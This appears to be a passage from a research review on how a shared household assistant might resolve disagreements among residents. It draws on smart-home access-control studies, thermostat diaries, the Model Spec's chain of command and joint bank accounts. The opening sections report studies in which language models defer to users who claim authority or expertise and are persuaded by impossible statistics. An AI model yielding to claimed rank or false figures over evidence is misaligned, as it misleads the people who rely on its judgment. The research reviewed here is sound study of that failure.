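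Claimed rank has a similar effect. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three small models wrong hints on medical questions, and the models followed the hints more often when the supposed speaker had more authority. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) finds the same kind of hierarchy across four levels of expertise in science, law and medicine. According to *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), models generally yield more often as a user's objection goes from neutral to assertive to a claim of expertise in the field. This supports the worry of Yang and colleagues that assertive wording could settle a conflict.

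In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible claim could reverse this preference. This seems to conflict with the small effect of repeated reports on Qwen3.5-27B. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues spelled out which reports came from the same observation.

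Asking people "How do you know?" helps less if the model can't judge the answer. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. A lone dissenter had little influence when only stating an estimate, but a great deal after describing a plausible method. Adding valid statistics increased that influence further, and adding impossible statistics produced about 74 percent of the same increase.

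The models could often spot the impossible figures when they reviewed the dissenter's claim by itself. Telling them to check the statistics during the discussion didn't solve the problem, because models that doubted false figures more also doubted valid ones more. In a household, this is a reason to prefer short answers that someone can check. Ana can confirm "I felt water under the hose" with her hand, whereas a precise figure for the water pressure may persuade the model even if it's false.

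### The missing experiment

A search found no test of a shared household assistant whose users know different amounts. The tests with several users specify who has authority but leave out who is right. The tests of reliability specify who is right but leave out authority, and their sources have no wishes for the assistant to serve.

An experiment could combine the two by giving Ana, Ben and Carla separate records and separate rights to decide. Researchers would swap Ana's and Ben's records on plumbing without changing their authority, then swap their authority without changing their records. Only the first swap should change the assistant's estimate of whether the hose leaks, and only the second should change the temperature it sets in a room that one of them has the right to control. Changing who speaks last or most firmly should not change either result.

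The test should also let the assistant ask questions before it acts, which the tests of reliability didn't allow. Researchers could then score the harm it causes as well as its accuracy, counting a flood as 2,000 euros and a night's delay as 2 euros. A short program that uses log-odds weights to decide about the hose and follows the agreed authority over the room would serve as the baseline.

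## What households do and what products offer them

The proposed experiment assumes that a household has agreed on who controls each room. In the homes researchers have studied, people seldom enter such agreements into their software, and whoever installed the devices has much of the control.

### Who ends up in control

In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) combined an online survey with hour-long interviews. They call the people who add new functions to a smart home "pilot" users and the people who live with the result "passenger" users. They found this division was common in homes with several people. These homes reflected the pilots' values, which made it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives.

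The division can start without anyone wanting power. Somebody has to create the account, connect the devices and name them, and that person finds every later change easier. Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026), in *Control in Context*, interviewed a man whose app tied its routines to a single account, so his wife couldn't change the ones he added. Another owner had to relearn how to set up a routine every time. Someone who sets up a routine once a year will probably leave it to the person who does it every week.

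The account holder therefore often knows more than the others, but mainly about the system. In the invented household, Ana knows which app starts the washing machine and what the assistant calls it, but not whether the hose leaks. An assistant that let the account holder decide would be right about the hose 60 percent of the time, which is worse than following Ben or taking a majority vote. The same rule would do well on electricity prices, but only because Ana also happens to know about those.

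An account can also give its holder information that the others lack. One person Zaidi and colleagues interviewed could see the thermostat's history in the manufacturer's app but not in the whole-home hub. If only Ana can open the washing machine's fault log, she may know about an error that Ben never saw. The assistant can show Ben the log, and then her account gives Ana no advantage in judging the hose.

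Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, describe a woman who gave her husband the "child" role after he accidentally paired some devices several times. The role stopped him from changing rooms and permissions, which was a reasonable response to his mistake. But an assistant that treated the role as a general ranking, rather than a judgment of his technical skill, would also discount what he said about a leaking pipe.

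### The permissions people want and the ones they use

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 425 people in the United States about who should control smart devices. Each participant considered one of 22 things a device can do, such as playing music or deleting a lock's records, and said whether each of six kinds of people should be able to do it always, sometimes or never. The table gives the average share who answered "always" for five of the six kinds of people.

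| Who wants to use the device | Always allow |
|---|---|
| Spouse | 93.5% |
| Visiting family member | 18.1% |
| Babysitter | 10.3% |
| Eight-year-old child | 8.3% |
| Neighbour | 0.7% |

Respondents often explained their answers about spouses by saying that they trusted their spouse completely and that married partners should be equal. But nobody asked the spouses, and a respondent who says they would share control may still be the only one at home who knows how to use the controls.

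Answers also varied between functions of the same device. Averaged over the six kinds of people, about 33 percent would never let the person play music through a voice assistant, but 60 percent would never let them order goods through it. For live video, 57 percent would never give access to a visiting relative, but only 33 percent would never give it to a babysitter, because watching the child is the babysitter's job. This is a form of authority by topic that depends on what a person is there to do as well as how close they are to the family. Only about 19 people judged each function, so the figures for single functions are rough.

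Some respondents did consider competence. Age mattered to 78 percent on average, usually as a sign of whether someone would use a device responsibly, though one person said skill with technology mattered and age did not. About half said a person's recent use of a device should affect their access. One respondent would trust a child more after seeing the child use it responsibly. This kind of track record measures careful use of the device, whereas log-odds weights require a record of being right about the matter in dispute.

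Households in one study kept few access restrictions after trying them. Zeng and Roesner built an app that could limit access by role, by location, or by whether a supervising adult was nearby. It could also ask a person with more rights for permission on the spot. Seven households near Seattle, with 19 active participants, used it for about a month. Most tried out the restrictions in the first few days and then chose the loosest settings. Only one household kept any. Its three roommates each reserved control of their own bedroom light, and none of them tried to use another's.

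Participants usually gave trust as their reason for not restricting access. They also wanted to switch off forgotten lights from elsewhere, and one man said he and his partner needed to do this more often than they needed to restrict each other. Some had planned restrictions but never set them up. One woman wanted her nanny to control devices only while in the house, but found it too much trouble to add the nanny to the app.

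The number of settings was also a problem. The app offered three location options for each person and each device, so a home with three people and 14 devices would have to look through 126 options. Dividing decisions by topic would add even more choices if the household had to fill in a form for every subject. Asking "Who should decide about this?" when a conflict first comes up would be less work.

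These results don't show that households can do without rules, because Zeng and Roesner recruited people through advertisements aimed at smart home enthusiasts, the households were generally cooperative, and many of the devices were lights. Trust also works only when people realise they are affecting someone else. Ben would never turn off Carla's bedroom light on purpose, but he could do it by telling the assistant to turn off everything upstairs. Zeng and Roesner suggest that the system ask "Are you sure?" when a command would affect another person's bedroom or disturb people in the room.

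### Disagreements that leave the thermostat alone

Heating gives a better idea of how often people disagree and what they do about it. For *Thermostat wars?*, Sintov, White and Walpole asked 112 people in Columbus, Ohio, every evening for two weeks whether anyone had changed the thermostat that day and what the household had said about the temperature. They received entries for 1,413 of the 1,568 household-days.

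Sintov and colleagues sorted the discussions by whether people agreed at the start and at the end:

| Type of discussion | At the start | At the end | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Agree | Agree | 55 |
| Compromise | Disagree | Agree | 58 |
| Conflict | Disagree | Disagree | 31 |

Other entries mentioned a discussion but gave too little detail to classify. In the classified entries, people initially disagreed on 89 days, about 6 percent of the days with an entry, and reached agreement on about two thirds of those. An assistant would therefore have no disagreement about heating to settle on most evenings, and when there was one, the household would often settle it without help.

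After allowing for whether anyone was too hot or too cold, the odds that somebody changed the thermostat were about a quarter as high on days with an unresolved disagreement as on days without one. On days with an agreement or a compromise, they were more than twice as high. People who can't agree seem to leave the setting where it is, as they would if any objection could block a change. The cause could also run the other way, if people were still arguing because somebody had refused to change the setting.

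Keeping the current setting favors the person who chose it. If Ana programmed the heating and Carla finds it cold, a rule that keeps the setting until everyone agrees will give Ana what she wants every night. The diaries contain a hint of this imbalance. Women reported discomfort on more days than men and were less likely to report agreements and compromises. Sintov and colleagues suggest that men may get their way more often, but the diaries didn't record who started a discussion or who gave in. Only one person reported from each home, and 79 percent of the sample had household incomes above 100,000 dollars.

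*From thermal comfort to conflict* (Sovacool, Martiskainen and colleagues, 2020), which draws on diaries and interviews from 100 homes in England and Wales, reports 20 examples of conflict over heating, between couples, roommates, parents and children, hosts and guests, and landlords and tenants. Some were minor differences in taste. In others, people arguing about the heating were really complaining that someone else was lazy, careless or wasteful. An assistant could separate Ana's belief about the electricity bill from her wish for a cool room and still miss that she is annoyed with Ben for leaving windows open, which a better estimate of the bill wouldn't resolve.

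### Which routine people want to win

Two automated routines can also conflict when nobody is arguing. Zaidi and colleagues tested in their 2023 survey what people want to happen then. They received 197 full responses and kept 116, after removing people who finished too quickly or gave inconsistent details about themselves. Each respondent read four of 20 situations in which a new routine needed a device that a running routine was already using. They then rated five to nine possible outcomes for each situation. The outcomes came from ten ways of handling the conflict, including these six:

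| Approach | The running routine | The new routine |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Stops for good | Starts at once |
| Overwrite | Loses only its commands for the disputed device | Starts at once |
| Pause | Waits, then continues | Starts at once |
| Execute | Keeps to its schedule | Keeps to its schedule |
| Delay | Finishes | Starts afterwards |
| Cancel | Finishes | Never starts |

Truncate had the highest average rating and Cancel the lowest, but the differences were small. Every approach averaged between 3 (neutral) and 4 (slightly satisfied), and most margins of error overlapped. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the newer routine as more urgent.

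The survey was about a person living alone, so this finding doesn't show that the latest instruction should win in a shared household. Someone who starts a new routine has often changed their mind or moved on to another activity, so their newer instruction is the better guide to what they want now. But if Carla's routine interrupts Ana's, the assistant can't infer from that whether Ana has changed her mind.

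In nearly half of the situations, one outcome was clearly the favourite, but the approach that produced it varied. In one situation, a routine controlled the front door while the respondent was trying to get in. Pause and two other approaches let the person in and locked the door five minutes later, and 61 of 74 ratings of this outcome were favourable. Delay kept the door locked overnight, and 48 of 74 ratings of that outcome were favourable. One of the approaches that did well here, which undoes the running routine, starts the new one and then repeats the old one, did much worse than Overwrite in another situation.

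Safety did change people's answers. Of the 148 explanations that 37 respondents wrote, 78 were about comfort and only 14 about safety. But in situations involving a door lock, nearly everyone who gave a reason mentioned safety. The order of the routines is a poor guide in such cases, as the earlier example of the smoke alarm and the nightly lock shows. If the alarm has already unlocked the door, the system should cancel the locking routine when it comes due. If the locking routine is already running when the smoke starts, the system should stop it. Both choices keep the exit open, but only the second gives priority to the newer routine.

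The same thing happened with less dangerous conflicts. One respondent didn't want a new routine to interrupt a work meeting, and another wanted a meeting to interrupt a routine that was already playing sound. Both put the meeting first. An assistant that learned from the second person that the newer activity takes priority would wrongly interrupt the first person's meeting.

People's values didn't always predict how they rated an outcome. Two respondents said they cared about keeping to their own schedules, but because their schedules were different, one was satisfied or slightly satisfied with outcomes that the other rated slightly unsatisfying. Zaidi and colleagues' statistical model included both the approach and the situation, but explained very little of the variation in ratings. This is a reason to ask people in a household which outcome they want instead of guessing from a general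 value such as comfort.

It is still unknown whether household role changes these preferences, because every respondent imagined being the only person in the home. Zaidi and colleagues give the example of one person who wants the air conditioning on and another who has asthma and wants it off most of the time. They expect the result to depend on factors such as the people's relationship, their ages and who set up the devices. Role probably matters, since people in the survey by He and colleagues gave a spouse and an eight-year-old very different rights, but the questions covered who may use a device, not whose routine should take priority.

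### Switches, apps and hubs

A person whose instruction the assistant overrules can often walk over to the device and press a button. *Control in Context*, the 2026 study, examined when people do this. It used 43 valid survey responses from owners of at least four smart devices, and interviews with eight of them. The researchers compared three main ways of controlling a device: its own buttons, its manufacturer's app, and a hub such as Alexa or Google Home that controls several brands.

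Few people used only one method to control their devices. About half of the survey respondents used voice commands, and a third used routines. Hubs were more common among people with more devices. One interviewee with nearly 50 devices relied heavily on a hub, despite having trouble remembering the devices' names. People switched to a manufacturer's app for detailed settings that the hub didn't offer, and to the device itself when something failed.

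In the survey, 65 percent had had a device that didn't work as intended, and 28 percent had had repeated problems. Half described restarting the device, while only 12 percent had contacted technical support. One interviewee always checked the app to see whether the heating had come on. People who doubt that a hub has carried out a command may not readily accept its decision about which person to obey.

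Some apparent conflicts may also come from the assistant's errors. In the survey, 23 percent reported that a device had misunderstood a voice command. If Ana says "eleven" and the assistant hears "seven", the washing machine will start while Carla is cooking, and Carla may blame Ana for ignoring her. Repeating an unusual or risky instruction back to the speaker would catch some of these errors before the assistant weighs one person's instructions against another's.

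The study had only one respondent per home, so like the 2023 survey it couldn't test whether the person who set up the system prefers different methods from everyone else. The interviews do show that households negotiate over the system. One respondent didn't much care about the brand, and their partner wanted everything on Alexa to keep it simple, so the partner's preference shaped the system. That is a fair way to choose a brand, but the choice also affects who can edit routines later.

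Zaidi and colleagues recommend that hubs treat routines as shared property by default, with roles, joint editing and a history of changes. The history would let Ben see that Ana had scheduled the washing machine and that nobody had asked about the hose. Messaging him about every change would probably be too much. In the homes Zeng and Roesner studied, 14 of the 19 participants left all notifications on, but some found them annoying or useless. In one house, each person who came through the front door triggered both the doorbell and a door sensor, producing four messages. People in small flats could already hear who had come in.

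### What products let a household specify

Device makers have mostly offered roles that say what a person may do. He and colleagues and Zeng and Roesner described several products as they were in 2018 and 2019:

| Product | How it distinguished between users |
|---|---|
| Nest thermostat | Full access or none |
| August door lock | Owner or guest |
| Kwikset Kevo door lock | Access could be limited in time |
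| Apple HomeKit | Full control or viewing only, and control from anywhere or only at home |
| Samsung SmartThings | One level for everybody |

All of these settings concern authority. A household could use them to stop a guest from unlocking the door at midnight, but not to record that Ben knows about plumbing.

Zeng and Roesner found that neither Google Home nor the Amazon Echo checked who was giving a command. Google Home could recognise a speaker to personalise reminders, but didn't use this for security. He et al. mention a Burger King advertisement that made Google Home devices read out an encyclopedia article about a hamburger. In one home that Zeng and Roesner studied, a woman let her mother-in-law control devices through the Echo, which bypassed every restriction in the app. The woman also wanted the Echo to recognise voices so that she could set limits for her youngest son, who had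 no phone but could talk to it.

An assistant that can't tell speakers apart can't use log-odds weights or let Carla decide about her own bedroom. It can't run a reliable majority vote either, because one person could vote twice. It can still follow the latest instruction or stop at any objection, since neither rule depends on who is speaking. Most of the rules a household might want therefore require voice recognition. That recognition also has to be reliable, because an assistant that mistakes Carla for Ben would give her guess about the hose an expert's weight.

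Assistants built on language models can follow much more flexible rules, if somebody supplies them. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version includes an updated "chain of command", which explains what instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both.

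This order determines what a home assistant should do if Ana asks for something the developer has forbidden, but it doesn't by itself rank Ana, Ben and Carla, who are all users. A developer could add a household rule at the middle level, for example that each person controls their own bedroom and that the assistant combines reports about leaks according to each person's competence. The model could then follow that rule when the three disagree, rather than inferring a ranking from who sounds most certain.

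Newsroom America reports that the revised document also has a new subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. An assistant that remembers Carla's complaint about the spin cycle could take it into account when Ana schedules a wash. Under the document, models should also consider the circumstances of the people an action affects, which would include Carla even if she never used the assistant. Both principles help an assistant notice Carla's interest, but the household still has to decide how much weight to give it against Ana's.

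### How banks handle two account holders

Banks have long taken instructions from two people who share one account. On many joint accounts, either holder can make a payment without asking the other. If one of them tells the bank about a dispute, it will usually stop acting on one person's instructions and wait until both agree, without trying to work out who is right.

In terms of the candidate rules, the bank lets either holder decide until somebody reports a dispute, and then any objection blocks the action. If a household assistant did the same, Ana could start the washing machine on a normal evening without asking anyone. Once Ben reported a leak, the assistant would leave the machine off until he withdrew his objection or somebody checked the hose. This would suit homes like those in the thermostat diaries, where people disagreed on few days, because nobody would have to vote on days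 when they agreed.

The arrangement works only if people hear about an action in time to object. Ben can't report a dispute about a wash if he learns of it only after there is water on the floor. The assistant would need to tell him beforehand about actions that could do serious damage, but not about minor ones such as turning on a light. Carla could also misuse the rule by reporting a dispute whenever she wanted a quiet night. A bank has the same problem when a spouse blocks an account out of spite, and it leaves the couple or a court to resolve it.

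Waiting for everyone to agree also works only when it is the safer choice. A delayed wash costs the invented household 2 euros, but turning off the heating during a frost could burst a pipe, and waiting for agreement could delay a call to the doctor. For heating and medical calls, the household would need to choose in advance what the assistant does during a dispute, such as keeping the flat at 16 degrees or calling the doctor when any one adult asks.
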